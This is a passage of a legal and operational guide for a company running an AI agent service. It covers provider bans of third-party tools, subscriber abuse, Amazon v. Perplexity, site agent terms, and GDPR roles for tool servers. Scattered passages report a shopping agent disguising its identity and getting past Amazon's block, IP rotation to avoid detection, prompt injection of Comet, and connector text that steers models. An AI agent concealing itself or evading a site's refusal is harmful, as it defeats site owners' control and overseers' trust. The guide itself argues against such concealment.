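In a thread on Google's forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one banned user reported getting no reply to appeals or emails. Steinberger called the bans "draconian". Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026) quotes him as saying that even Anthropic got in touch about problems first.

According to PiunikaWeb (2026), on 27 February Google readmitted everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. It still prohibited using an Antigravity login with third-party tools, naming OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, and directed their users to API keys.

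*Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, kept its subscriptions open to third-party agents in February, which made it more attractive to casual users. OpenAI had just hired OpenClaw's creator, so it had more to gain from this than its rivals. Operators should treat that openness as a commercial choice that OpenAI can reverse.

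### Harm, capacity or competition

A cut-off looks the same to an operator whether the provider wants to prevent harm, save computing power or hold back a rival, but the reason determines what might restore access. If the provider is worried about harm, the operator has to stop the conduct in question, and offering to pay more will not help. If the problem is capacity, moving to the API may solve it within hours. If the provider does not want the product on its models, neither remedy helps much.

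The OpenClaw dispute was mostly about capacity. Cherny wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", some of which ran around the clock. Anthropic's own tools also reuse more of the text its servers have already processed, so the same work costs less to run. Above all, Anthropic and Google both continued to allow OpenClaw for customers who paid through the API, which they would have had little reason to do if they had considered the tool dangerous.

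Critics suspect that competition played a part. On 15 February, OpenAI announced that it had hired Steinberger, and within about a week Google cut off OpenClaw's users. VentureBeat argued that Google was closing off one way for a tool linked to OpenAI to use Google's best models, and that providers want the revenue and usage data from agents for themselves. TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents* reports that Steinberger also thought the timing of Anthropic's April decision was no coincidence.

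The timing is weaker evidence against Anthropic because its first blocks came in January, before Steinberger joined OpenAI. But a price change can hurt a rival even if the provider made it to save money. The flat monthly price still covered Anthropic's own agents while OpenClaw users paid extra, and Cherny openly gave priority to customers of Anthropic's "products and API". The critics also have a good argument that less than a day's notice was very little for people who had built their work around a practice Anthropic had tolerated for months.

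Anthropic's Commercial Terms allow it to suspend even a paying customer if serving that customer would materially increase the cost of providing the service. The example company, whose agents might check flight prices all night, should ask its provider about volume before it advertises unlimited use.

### One abusive subscriber among 2,000

Suppose one subscriber uses the example company's agent to look for ways into strangers' accounts. The company sends all its traffic through a single API account, and its requests do not identify the subscriber.

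The provider sees a suspicious pattern from one company. If the provider follows OpenAI's usual process, the company gets errors and a warning email, and has about a week to stop the abuse. If the email arrives on a Friday evening in an inbox nobody checks, the company loses part of that week. If it cannot trace the requests to a subscriber in time, all 2,000 subscribers lose the service. At $20 a month each, refunds for a seven-day outage would come to about $9,300, which the company could not recover from the provider.

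The company can reduce this risk by sending the provider a per-user identifier with every request, a code that stays the same for each user. It should generate the code by hashing an internal account number, which produces a string that does not reveal who the user is. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Under its cybersecurity checks, it may cut off a whole organisation that sends none. If the organisation sends one for each user, OpenAI can limit the action to the affected user, after human review and warnings.

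Anthropic makes a weaker commitment. Its *API Safeguards Tools* states that identifiers let the company "more precisely pinpoint violations", but does not promise to spare the other subscribers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), which documents a service that passes requests to several providers, goes further and describes enforcement that targets the identifier instead of all of a customer's traffic. An operator that uses Claude should rely on Anthropic's wording, since Vercel cannot bind Anthropic.

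Blocking by identifier can also harm an innocent subscriber. OpenAI may completely block a subscriber's identifier after a violation it detects with high confidence, and it cannot currently unblock one. It currently applies these blocks to suspicious biology and chemistry requests but may change the criteria. If a prompt injection triggered such a block, the subscriber would lose access for something a stranger did. Giving that subscriber a new identifier without telling OpenAI would look like evasion, so the company running the service should contact OpenAI support first.

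The company's own bans matter because they let it act before the provider does. Anthropic advises operators to require sign-up, store an identifier with each API call, and warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders. OpenAI also expects operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The example company could compare payment cards and phone numbers at sign-up, though a determined user will still get past these checks. The whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, even if each one came under a different identifier.

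Anthropic's rule against evading its bans covers "providing access to a person or entity that was previously banned". Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, so some of the company's 2,000 subscribers may well have lost a Claude account, and the company has no obvious way to check. Anthropic would probably not punish the company for serving such a person unknowingly, but the company would be in a much weaker position if the subscriber had mentioned the ban when signing up.

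### Keeping a second provider ready

Molina concluded that a company should not rely on a single provider. For the example company, that means opening an account with a second provider, making its product comply with that provider's policy, and testing its agent on that provider's model before any suspension. Doing this work after a suspension would take longer than the 15 hours Belo waited.

The second provider should supply a different model. If Anthropic suspended the company and the company kept using Claude through a cloud reseller, Anthropic could treat that as evading the ban, because its policy also covers customers who use Claude through resellers. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines would avoid this problem, but the company would have to pay for and maintain the machines.

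Software can switch providers automatically, and Vercel's service sends the same identifier to whichever provider handles the request. The identifier helps the second provider spot an abuser, but the abuser's requests can put the company's accounts with both providers at risk. The company should suspend the abusive subscriber before it moves the others to the second provider. It also needs to check unfinished tasks, because a new model that takes over halfway through a booking might pay for the same flight twice.

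## Deciding whether an agent may enter a website or account

When a subscriber asks the example company's agent to reorder printer ink, the agent accesses a shop's computers, usually through the subscriber's own account. The subscriber has agreed to this, but the shop may object. In the United States, computer-access law settles some of these conflicts, and contracts and technical blocks settle most of the rest.

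### What a site owner has to prove

To win a civil CFAA claim, a site's operator must prove every element Cooley lists: intentional access, a lack of authorization, information obtained from a protected computer, and total losses of at least $5,000 within one year. Parties rarely dispute that the agent obtained information from a protected computer, because nearly every computer connected to the internet is protected and an agent obtains information when it reads a page.

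The loss requirement is easier to meet than it looks because a site can try to count its investigation costs. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) claimed the cost of tracing Perplexity's agent and developing ways to block it. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of engineers' time would reach the $5,000 threshold. An operator adds to the site's costs each time it updates its software to get past a new block. Amazon met the threshold in the trial court, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

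Most disputes over agents therefore depend on whether the defendant accessed the site and, if so, whose authorization counted. California's CDAFA raises the same two issues but defines access more broadly.

### Van Buren, Power Ventures and BrandTotal

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA when he took a private payment to search a database that his job entitled him to use. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, people exceed their authorization when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason. The Court also treated access as entry into a system or a part of one. On this reasoning, a subscriber who may see their own order history should not violate the CFAA by reading it with software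 the shop objects to.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the most dangerous precedent for an operator. Power Ventures ran a service that brought a person's social-media accounts together in one place. Users gave it their Facebook logins, and it caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook. Facebook blocked the service and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power Ventures carried on. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their credentials, and that continued access after the letter violated the CFAA. The court added that breaking a site's terms of use is not enough for liability without something more, which a letter or a clear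 block can supply.

In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a California trial judge declined to find a violation where a browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The judge reasoned that the extension was not communicating with Meta's servers.

A shopping agent in the user's own browser acts inside an account with the user's permission, as Power Ventures did, but it runs on the user's computer, as BrandTotal's extension did.

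### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

The conflict started before Perplexity released its Comet browser. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

The Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, shopped in users' own Amazon accounts. Amazon noticed this in August 2025. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser, but Comet's identified it as Google Chrome. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

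According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. In November, Amazon sued in federal court in California under the CFAA and the CDAFA.

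Perplexity answered that users' credentials stay on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon was developing its own shopping agents, including "Buy For Me".

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The order barred the Assistant from Amazon and, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one of the three judges at the June hearing worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the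 order.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The three judges threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, but this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser contacted them.

This let the court distinguish the older cases. In *Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without first going through a user's machine, and the judges assumed there was access, with little discussion, because the parties were disputing authorization. The Assistant did more than BrandTotal's extension, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

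The court also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil suits and prosecutions, so courts resolve ambiguities "against liability" in both, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. The judges feared that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

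Amazon's CDAFA claim failed for the same reason. California's statute defines access broadly, so that it includes causing input to a computer or causing it to process data, as well as entering it. But the provision Amazon relied on applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and the court decided that this person was the user. The California suit against OpenAI also includes CDAFA claims, but there the dispute is about a break-in that no user requested.

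An injunction also requires a likelihood of harm that money cannot repair. Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product. The court found this argument weak and abstract, and was not convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns either.

The judges cautioned against reading the opinion too broadly, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled only on access in the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, based on the evidence so far. They said that a more autonomous agent, or one in more direct contact with a site's servers, might lead to a different result. ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

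Amazon soon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the ruling stands. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges about its servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. No ruling on it had appeared by early December.

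### Testing the court's reasoning

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and accessing a computer means entering it.
2. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the person who enters.
3. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's servers, but the user's browser did.
4. The user directed the visit.
5. Therefore the user accessed Amazon, and Perplexity did not.

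*Van Buren* gives good support for defining access as entry, but that definition leaves room to argue about whether controlling a machine remotely counts as entry. In its appeal brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon compared Perplexity to someone who sends a mail bomb and blames the postman. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that a company can never enter a system through someone else's machine. But it fits Comet badly, because the postman doesn't know what is in the parcel, whereas the Comet user asked Comet to do the shopping.

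Calling the Assistant a tool settles less than the opinion suggests. Companies count as persons under the statute, and people often use tools to break into computers, so the court still has to say who was using the Assistant. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports Perplexity's argument that a Comet user who visits Amazon is no different from a Safari user who does so, and nobody thinks Apple is accessing Amazon in that case. But the Assistant chooses which buttons to press, and Safari does not. Amazon noted that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper, and the judges did not say which comparison was right.

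The August ruling depends mostly on the factual claim about Perplexity's servers. The parties' descriptions of the system agreed on that claim during the appeal, but Amazon now disputes it in the amended complaint. If Amazon proves that the servers did more than the judges believed, the ruling will protect Perplexity much less.

For many ordinary tasks, the weakest premise is that the user directed the agent to enter the site. In its petition for a new hearing, Amazon gave the example of a user who types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software picks Amazon, logs in with the user's stored credentials and clicks through the account. It is hard to say that this user decided to enter Amazon's computers. The refusal to rehear the case does not resolve this problem, because a court can decline a new hearing without endorsing every part of an opinion.

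The CDAFA holding is also open to doubt. The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the only person who caused the access, but two parties can cause the same event. Perplexity's instructions cause input to Amazon's computers even if they pass through the user's browser first. California's courts have final authority over the meaning of a California statute and could disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

The ruling therefore has the strongest support when a user names the shop and watches the agent work, and weaker support as the software makes more of the choices.

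### Hosted browsers

In the hosted version of the example service, the company's machines request pages from the shop directly. The company therefore can't rely on the fact that saved Perplexity, and *Power Ventures* becomes the closest precedent.

The company could still argue that the subscriber is the one who acts. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman raises a copyright case about Cablevision, which sold a remote video recorder. The recordings sat on the company's equipment, but the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who orders ink through a remote browser is the one using the website. However, pressing "record" produces one predictable copy, while an agent makes dozens of choices the subscriber never sees. The Ninth Circuit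 also said that direct contact between servers could change its answer, so the company should not base its business on the Cablevision argument.

If a court finds that the company accessed the site, the outcome depends on whether that access was authorized. The subscriber's permission is a respectable defence until the site objects, but *Power Ventures* probably defeats it once the site has sent a cease-and-desist letter. Chesney reached the same conclusion about an AI agent in an injunction order. The Ninth Circuit threw that order out on the question of access, without saying that Chesney was wrong about authorization.

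### Scheduled tasks

Suppose a subscriber tells the agent to reorder dog food from a named shop on the first of every month, and the agent places the order while the subscriber is asleep. The subscriber still chose the shop, the product and the date, just as a customer who schedules a bank payment is seen as the one who decided to pay. The August ruling should therefore cover the order on the local version.

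An instruction such as "keep the house stocked" is riskier because the agent decides when and where to buy, and the subscriber may not learn which sites it entered. This is close to the greater autonomy the Ninth Circuit left for a future case. The company can easily reduce the risk by having the subscriber pick the permitted shops when setting up the task.

A local browser cannot run scheduled tasks while the subscriber's computer is off, so customers will ask for tasks that run in the cloud. The agent would then connect without going through the user's computer and without the user watching. Of all the designs considered here, an unattended agent that runs on the company's servers and chooses which shops to visit has the least protection.

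### Agents that hide

Perplexity won its appeal even though its Comet browser had identified itself as Chrome and got past a block. Concealment mainly matters to whether a visitor had authorization. The judges decided the case on the question of access and never reached authorization, so the disguise did not affect the outcome.

An operator should not take this as permission. A hosted service may well have to argue that its access was authorized, and disguising its agent after a site has refused it would badly damage that argument. The *Power Ventures* court wrote that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse someone whose permission has been revoked. Concealment would also help a site show bad faith in a tort claim, and it would probably breach Anthropic's rule against circumventing other platforms' terms.

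A site that can recognise an agent can block it, so Perplexity's reluctance to identify its agent is understandable. But a service that works only while its agent goes unrecognised can lose access when a site improves its detection. The example company should give its agent a user-agent string that identifies it or, better, sign the agent's requests cryptographically, as OpenAI's cloud browser does. Signatures are hard to forge, unlike user-agent strings, which anyone can copy.

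### Contract terms and agent clauses

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. That footnote may matter more to operators than the ruling itself.

Amazon's Conditions of Use include what Kaba called "Agent Terms". As Kaba described them, agents must identify themselves in Amazon's store. Amazon also expects operators to respect its decisions about what agents may do there, so an agent that identifies itself may still be refused entry.

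Amazon's treatment of Muse, Meta's personal agent, shows how it applies these rules. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and scrapes account data. Meta had said at launch that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them.

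eBay took a different approach. When it revised its User Agreement in early 2026, it added "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models to the automated tools that need its permission. The clause also covered any process that tries to place orders without human review. An approval screen might therefore help on eBay, although the company would be wise to get eBay's permission anyway. Both platforms can change their terms at any time, so the company should save a dated copy of the version it relied on.

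These terms bind the subscriber. A shop is unlikely to sue a customer over a small order, but it can close the customer's account. A subscriber who loses years of purchased films or their seller rating because of one automated order will blame the company that supplied the agent.

The company may also be bound by a shop's terms. An employee who opens an account to test the agent has probably accepted the terms on the company's behalf. A court may also find that the company accepted them if it kept using the site after receiving a letter that pointed them out. Even if the company has no contract with the shop, it could face a claim that it induced subscribers to break theirs.

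*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that a company can win the argument about hacking and still have to stop collecting data. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and persuaded the Ninth Circuit that this was probably not access without authorization under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with a consent judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. Perplexity could end up in the same position.

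### Trespass, trademark, anti-circumvention and blocking

Trespass to chattels is a tort that protects movable property, including servers. California's Supreme Court limited it in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a former employee had sent Intel's staff emails criticizing the company. The court held that electronic messages are not a trespass if they neither damage the computer system nor impair how it works. A single agent buying one item is very unlikely to do either, but two thousand agents checking the same ticket page every few seconds might. The company running the agents can avoid this problem by limiting how often they access any one site.

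Trademark law protects the signs customers use to recognise a business. The company may generally say in plain words that its agent can shop at a named store, if that is true. It should not put the store's logo on its sign-up page or suggest a partnership. If the agent shows subscribers a copy of the store's checkout page, they should be able to tell who runs the copy.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the federal anti-circumvention law, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work, which web pages usually contain. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a software firm supplied ticket brokers with a program that bypassed Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, and a California judge found that Ticketmaster would probably win on this theory, among others. A company whose agent logs in with the subscriber's own valid password is in a better position, because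 some courts have held that using a valid password is not circumvention.

Goldman thinks the Ticketmaster case may also affect whether the law treats a tool's provider or its user as the actor. The brokers ran the software, but as Goldman understands the facts, RMG kept helping by relaying purchase requests through a range of internet addresses to avoid blocks. A court might treat a provider as the actor once it helps enough. Goldman calls the line "undefined and currently invisible", so he expects inconsistent rulings and high defence costs. An operator that rotates its agents' internet addresses to avoid detection risks being treated as the actor itself.

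A website can block agents without going to court. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon extended its robots.txt file to bar two more OpenAI programs, including the one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such a file is not legally binding. The file is still evidence that the agent's operator knew what the site's owner wanted. The Muse notice is much stronger evidence, because it interrupts the visit and explains why. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

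### Whether sites should be able to refuse agents

Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that it spent billions of dollars on a shopping experience that agents skip. For example, the Assistant did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery, and customers who use an agent may never see recommendations based on their past purchases. On security, Amazon cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data or trusting a phishing email.

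Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute told the court that Amazon's reading of the statutes would chill public-interest journalism and research, according to Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*. Reporters and researchers also use software to collect information from sites whose owners would prefer they didn't. EFF, which filed its own brief, praised the ruling for its sensible technical view of who operates the tool. Kieran McCarthy, the lawyer who wrote the post on Goldman's blog, had called Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. He welcomed the appeal ruling but thought Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

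Goldman sees serious drawbacks both to giving sites the power to exclude visitors and to denying it. If every site can set legal limits on access through its terms, people will break rules they never read while doing ordinary things. But Amazon had stated its wishes about as clearly as anyone could, and server owners need some power to refuse visitors so they can keep out attackers.

Amazon's critics have the better argument on the CFAA. The statute can carry prison sentences, which makes it a poor way to decide whether a customer may use an assistant to shop, particularly when the store sells advertising and has a competing assistant. Amazon has a much stronger case that agents should identify themselves. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and a store that sees an odd order has good reason to want to know whether a person or a program placed it. Requiring agents to identify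 themselves would address most of the security concern without letting each site ban them, but no American court has adopted such a rule.

### A procedure for the example service

The company can run through the following checks before its agent enters a site:

1. **Refusal.** Has the site sent a letter, shown a notice or blocked the agent? If so, stop and do not try another route.
2. **Terms.** Do the site's terms ban agents or set conditions? Follow the conditions, and treat a ban as a refusal.
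3. **Account.** Does the page need a login? If it does, confirm that the account belongs to the subscriber or that its holder has given permission.
4. **Instruction.** Did the subscriber name the site or approve it from a list? If the agent picked it, ask before logging in.
5. **Identity.** Does the agent say truthfully what it is, and keep to a reasonable number of requests?

The refusal check is stricter than the August ruling requires of a local browser. The company needs this because a shop can still sue over its terms, and because Anthropic could suspend the company regardless of how a court ruled on access.

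| Situation | Local browser | Hosted browser |
|---|---|---|
| Public page, no objection from the site | Enter | Enter |
| Subscriber's account, terms allow agents or are silent | Enter | Enter, and stop if the site objects |
| Terms ban agents, but no letter or block | Do not enter. CFAA risk is low, but the subscriber may lose the account | Do not enter. CFAA risk is moderate and contract risk is higher |
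| Letter, notice or block | Stop. The August ruling is a defence to a CFAA claim in the Ninth Circuit, though not to a contract claim | Stop at once. *Power Ventures* probably makes further visits unlawful |
| Agent chose the site without asking | Ask the subscriber first | Ask the subscriber first |

When a subscriber asks for ink from a small stationery shop, the agent may place the order in both the local and hosted versions of the service, because the shop's terms do not mention agents, the account is the subscriber's own, and the agent identifies itself. If the shop later emails to object, the local service should remove the shop from its list. The hosted service should do so the same day and cancel any scheduled visits.

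A request to buy the ink on Amazon fails in both versions unless Amazon has agreed to admit the agent. The company can have the agent compare products elsewhere and give the subscriber a link to complete the purchase. This is less convenient than letting the agent buy the ink, as Perplexity's Comet does, but Perplexity has spent more than a year in court over that feature, and a company with 2,000 subscribers could not afford the same litigation.

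For sites that need a login, the company should build the local version first. Outside the western states, it should treat the August ruling as persuasive at best, because other federal appeals courts need not follow it. For subscribers abroad, their own countries' computer-misuse laws also apply. The hosted version makes sense for public pages and for sites that have agreed to admit the agent, where the company can offer overnight tasks without relying on an argument about who accessed the site.

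## Connecting external tool servers and sending personal data to them

The owner of a tool server usually wants agents to connect, whereas a shop may try to block them. The legal risk of connecting to a tool server therefore comes less from unauthorized access than from the data the agent sends. Nearly every useful request gives an outside company some of the subscriber's information, and often information about people who have never heard of the service.

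### One request, step by step

Suppose Maria Lopez, a subscriber in Dublin, connects the example company's agent to her account with a scheduling service in the United States. She types, "Find a time next week when Ana and I can visit Dad in the cardiology ward."

1. Maria signs in to the scheduling service and sees a list of permissions, such as reading and changing her calendar. Once she approves, the service gives the company an OAuth token. The company never sees her password.
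2. The server sends a list of its tools, describing what each one does and when to use it. The company's software puts these descriptions in front of the model.
3. The model picks a tool called "find free time" and fills in its fields. The tool needs two names and some dates. If it also has a field for the reason, the model may enter "visiting father in cardiology".
4. The company's software sends the request to the server with Maria's token.
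5. The server returns some free times, perhaps with other text. The model reads all of it before choosing its next action.

Maria approved access to her calendar but never saw the request, so she did not knowingly tell a scheduling company about her father's heart. The law firm Linklaters describes each such call as, in effect, a partial export of data, which even the company responsible for it may not notice. The model provider also receives the information. Providers use the term "connectors" for tool servers that users add to Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic tells developers that its telemetry for connectors includes everything sent to the server and everything that comes back.

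The text in steps 2 and 5 can steer the agent even without an attack. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study by the security vendor PromptArmor, gives the example of Aleph, a connector that tells agents to submit feedback whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. Its developer probably wants the feedback to fix bugs, but it could include confidential information from the user's work.

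| Party | What it could have done to protect the father's health information |
|---|---|
| Maria | Left the ward out of her instruction |
| Example company | Removed the reason before sending the request, or shown Maria the request first |
| Model provider | Trained the model to omit details a tool does not need |
| Scheduling service | Offered no field for the reason, or deleted the request after answering it |
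| Ana and her father | Nothing, because they did not know about the request |

### A reviewed directory or any address

The company could let subscribers choose from a list of servers that someone has reviewed, or let them type in any server's address.

Anthropic labels connectors by how closely it has checked them. It scans each submission automatically and normally lists it as a Community connector, without an in-depth review. It tests the tools of some popular connectors and labels those Verified, but warns that this "isn't a security audit". Users add Custom connectors by address, and Anthropic has not reviewed them. The labels affect how a connector appears and some of what it can display, but a Community connector's tools get the same access to data as any other tools the user connects.

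OpenAI also uses the word "verified", but to describe the developer. Its *Plugin guidelines* require developers to confirm their identity before submitting a plugin, which is OpenAI's name for an add-on that may include a tool server. Confirming identity helps someone find the developer after a leak, but it is little evidence of how well the server protects data. Anthropic's policy requires developers to verify that they control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic does not ask for technical proof that they own the domain.

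A review can also go out of date quickly. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live on Claude and ChatGPT, and 931 of them (37%) changed. At that rate, if the example company had approved 20 servers, about seven would have changed within six weeks. PromptArmor sells monitoring, so it has a reason to make change sound dangerous, and many of the changes only added features. But 664 tools changed the information they accept, and 21 connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Users rarely got a notice or a new request for consent.

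Dartmouth, an American university, treats every Claude connector as a new data pipeline. Once the university has approved a connector, other people on campus can install it without another review unless its scope changes. The example company could adopt the same rule if its software compared each server's current tools and permissions with the approved ones and suspended the connection when they differed.

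Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories serve their own products, so the company would have to keep its own list of servers for an agent it runs through an API. A listing in either directory could still be a useful first filter. If a user types in a server's address, the company may not know who owns the server, which country it is in or what happens to the data. Limiting unknown servers to read-only requests might satisfy the usage policies, but it does not solve this problem, because Maria's request only looked up free times and still disclosed her father's illness.

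The company should therefore stop letting ordinary subscribers connect to servers by typing in an address, and should review the servers they request most. Thirty servers would probably meet most of the demand from 2,000 people.

### What listed servers must promise

The rules for Anthropic's directory are in its Software Directory Policy. OpenAI's rules are in its *Plugin guidelines* and in its *App Developer Terms* (2025), which also cover custom connectors that never appear in its directory.

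| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Only what the tool needs, with no extra conversation data even for logs | Only what the tool needs, with no "just in case" fields |
| Chat history | No extracting data from Claude's memory, past chats or uploaded files | No requesting or reconstructing the full conversation |
| Forbidden data | No general list | Payment-card data, protected health information, government identifiers, passwords and keys |
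| Steering the model | No hidden instructions, and none fetched from elsewhere | No concealed behaviour or attempts to override safeguards |
| Security problems | Accept reports of vulnerabilities and investigate them | Tell OpenAI promptly about vulnerabilities and breaches |

Both companies require a privacy policy. Anthropic also requires secure OAuth sign-in for remote servers that need a login, and it rejects software that transfers money or carries advertising. Every tool must have a label showing whether it only reads data or can also destroy it. According to Anthropic, missing labels are the most common problem with submissions and account for 30% of rejections.

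These rules would have helped Maria, because a scheduling tool would have trouble showing that it needed the reason for a visit. But developers make these promises to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the promises cover use in those companies' products, so the example company cannot enforce them. The owner of an unlisted server may not have promised Anthropic anything.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees the third-party servers it lists. Anthropic tells users that it does not run these servers or control how they handle data. Under its Software Directory Terms, Anthropic also has no obligation to monitor listed software. OpenAI requires people to use apps at their own risk and tells them to read an app's terms and privacy policy before adding it. Under its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI is not liable for security failures caused by third-party services.

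The developers must compensate both providers for claims arising from their servers. The operator and the subscriber have no matching protection. If the example company published its own service as a ChatGPT app, it would owe OpenAI this indemnity with no stated cap, while OpenAI's total liability to the company under those terms would be capped at $100.

### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

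The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. It covers companies in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, so the example company is covered if it sells subscriptions in Ireland. The UK has a similar law.

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Joint controllers make these decisions together. An agent has no role of its own. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) attributes an agent's processing to the controller or processor that deploys it, according to a summary of its guidance on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

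For Maria's request, the roles are probably as follows.

| Party | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | None | The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities |
| Example company | Controller | It designed the agent and decides where data goes and how long to keep it |
| Model provider | Processor | It handles the text for the company under a data-processing agreement |
| Scheduling service | Separate controller | Maria has her own account there, under the service's own terms |
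| Ana and her father | Data subjects (the people the data describes) | They have rights but no duties |

The company's own role is the most debatable. Maria did not choose the model provider, decide what the company stores or negotiate any instructions about data, which suggests that the company is a controller. It could still argue that it is only her processor because it does what she types. Since a controller's duties are heavier, the company should plan to meet them.

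Small changes to the facts would change the roles. If Maria were a physiotherapist booking appointments for patients, she would be a controller, and the company would probably be her processor and need a written contract with her. If the company rented a translation server for all its subscribers, that server's owner would normally be the company's processor. If the company and the scheduling service designed a booking feature together and both decided what to do with the data, they would probably be joint controllers and have to agree on who handles which duties.

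Pearl Cohen, another law firm that summarises the Spanish guidance, notes that roles may shift during processing when several agents work together. A contract can clarify the roles. For example, OpenAI's app terms state that neither OpenAI nor the developer processes data on the other's behalf. Such a statement is useful evidence, but an authority will also look at who actually made the decisions.

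### What data-protection authorities have published

European authorities said a good deal about agents in 2026, but none of the statements described here is a binding decision against a company.

In a January report on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and that the choice of data and tools affects how the law applies. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO expressly states that the report is not "guidance" and does not set "formal regulatory expectations". The ICO also doubts that end users can always be responsible for governing an agent, so the burden may fall on suppliers. An operator is therefore unlikely to persuade the regulator by arguing that the subscriber picked the server.

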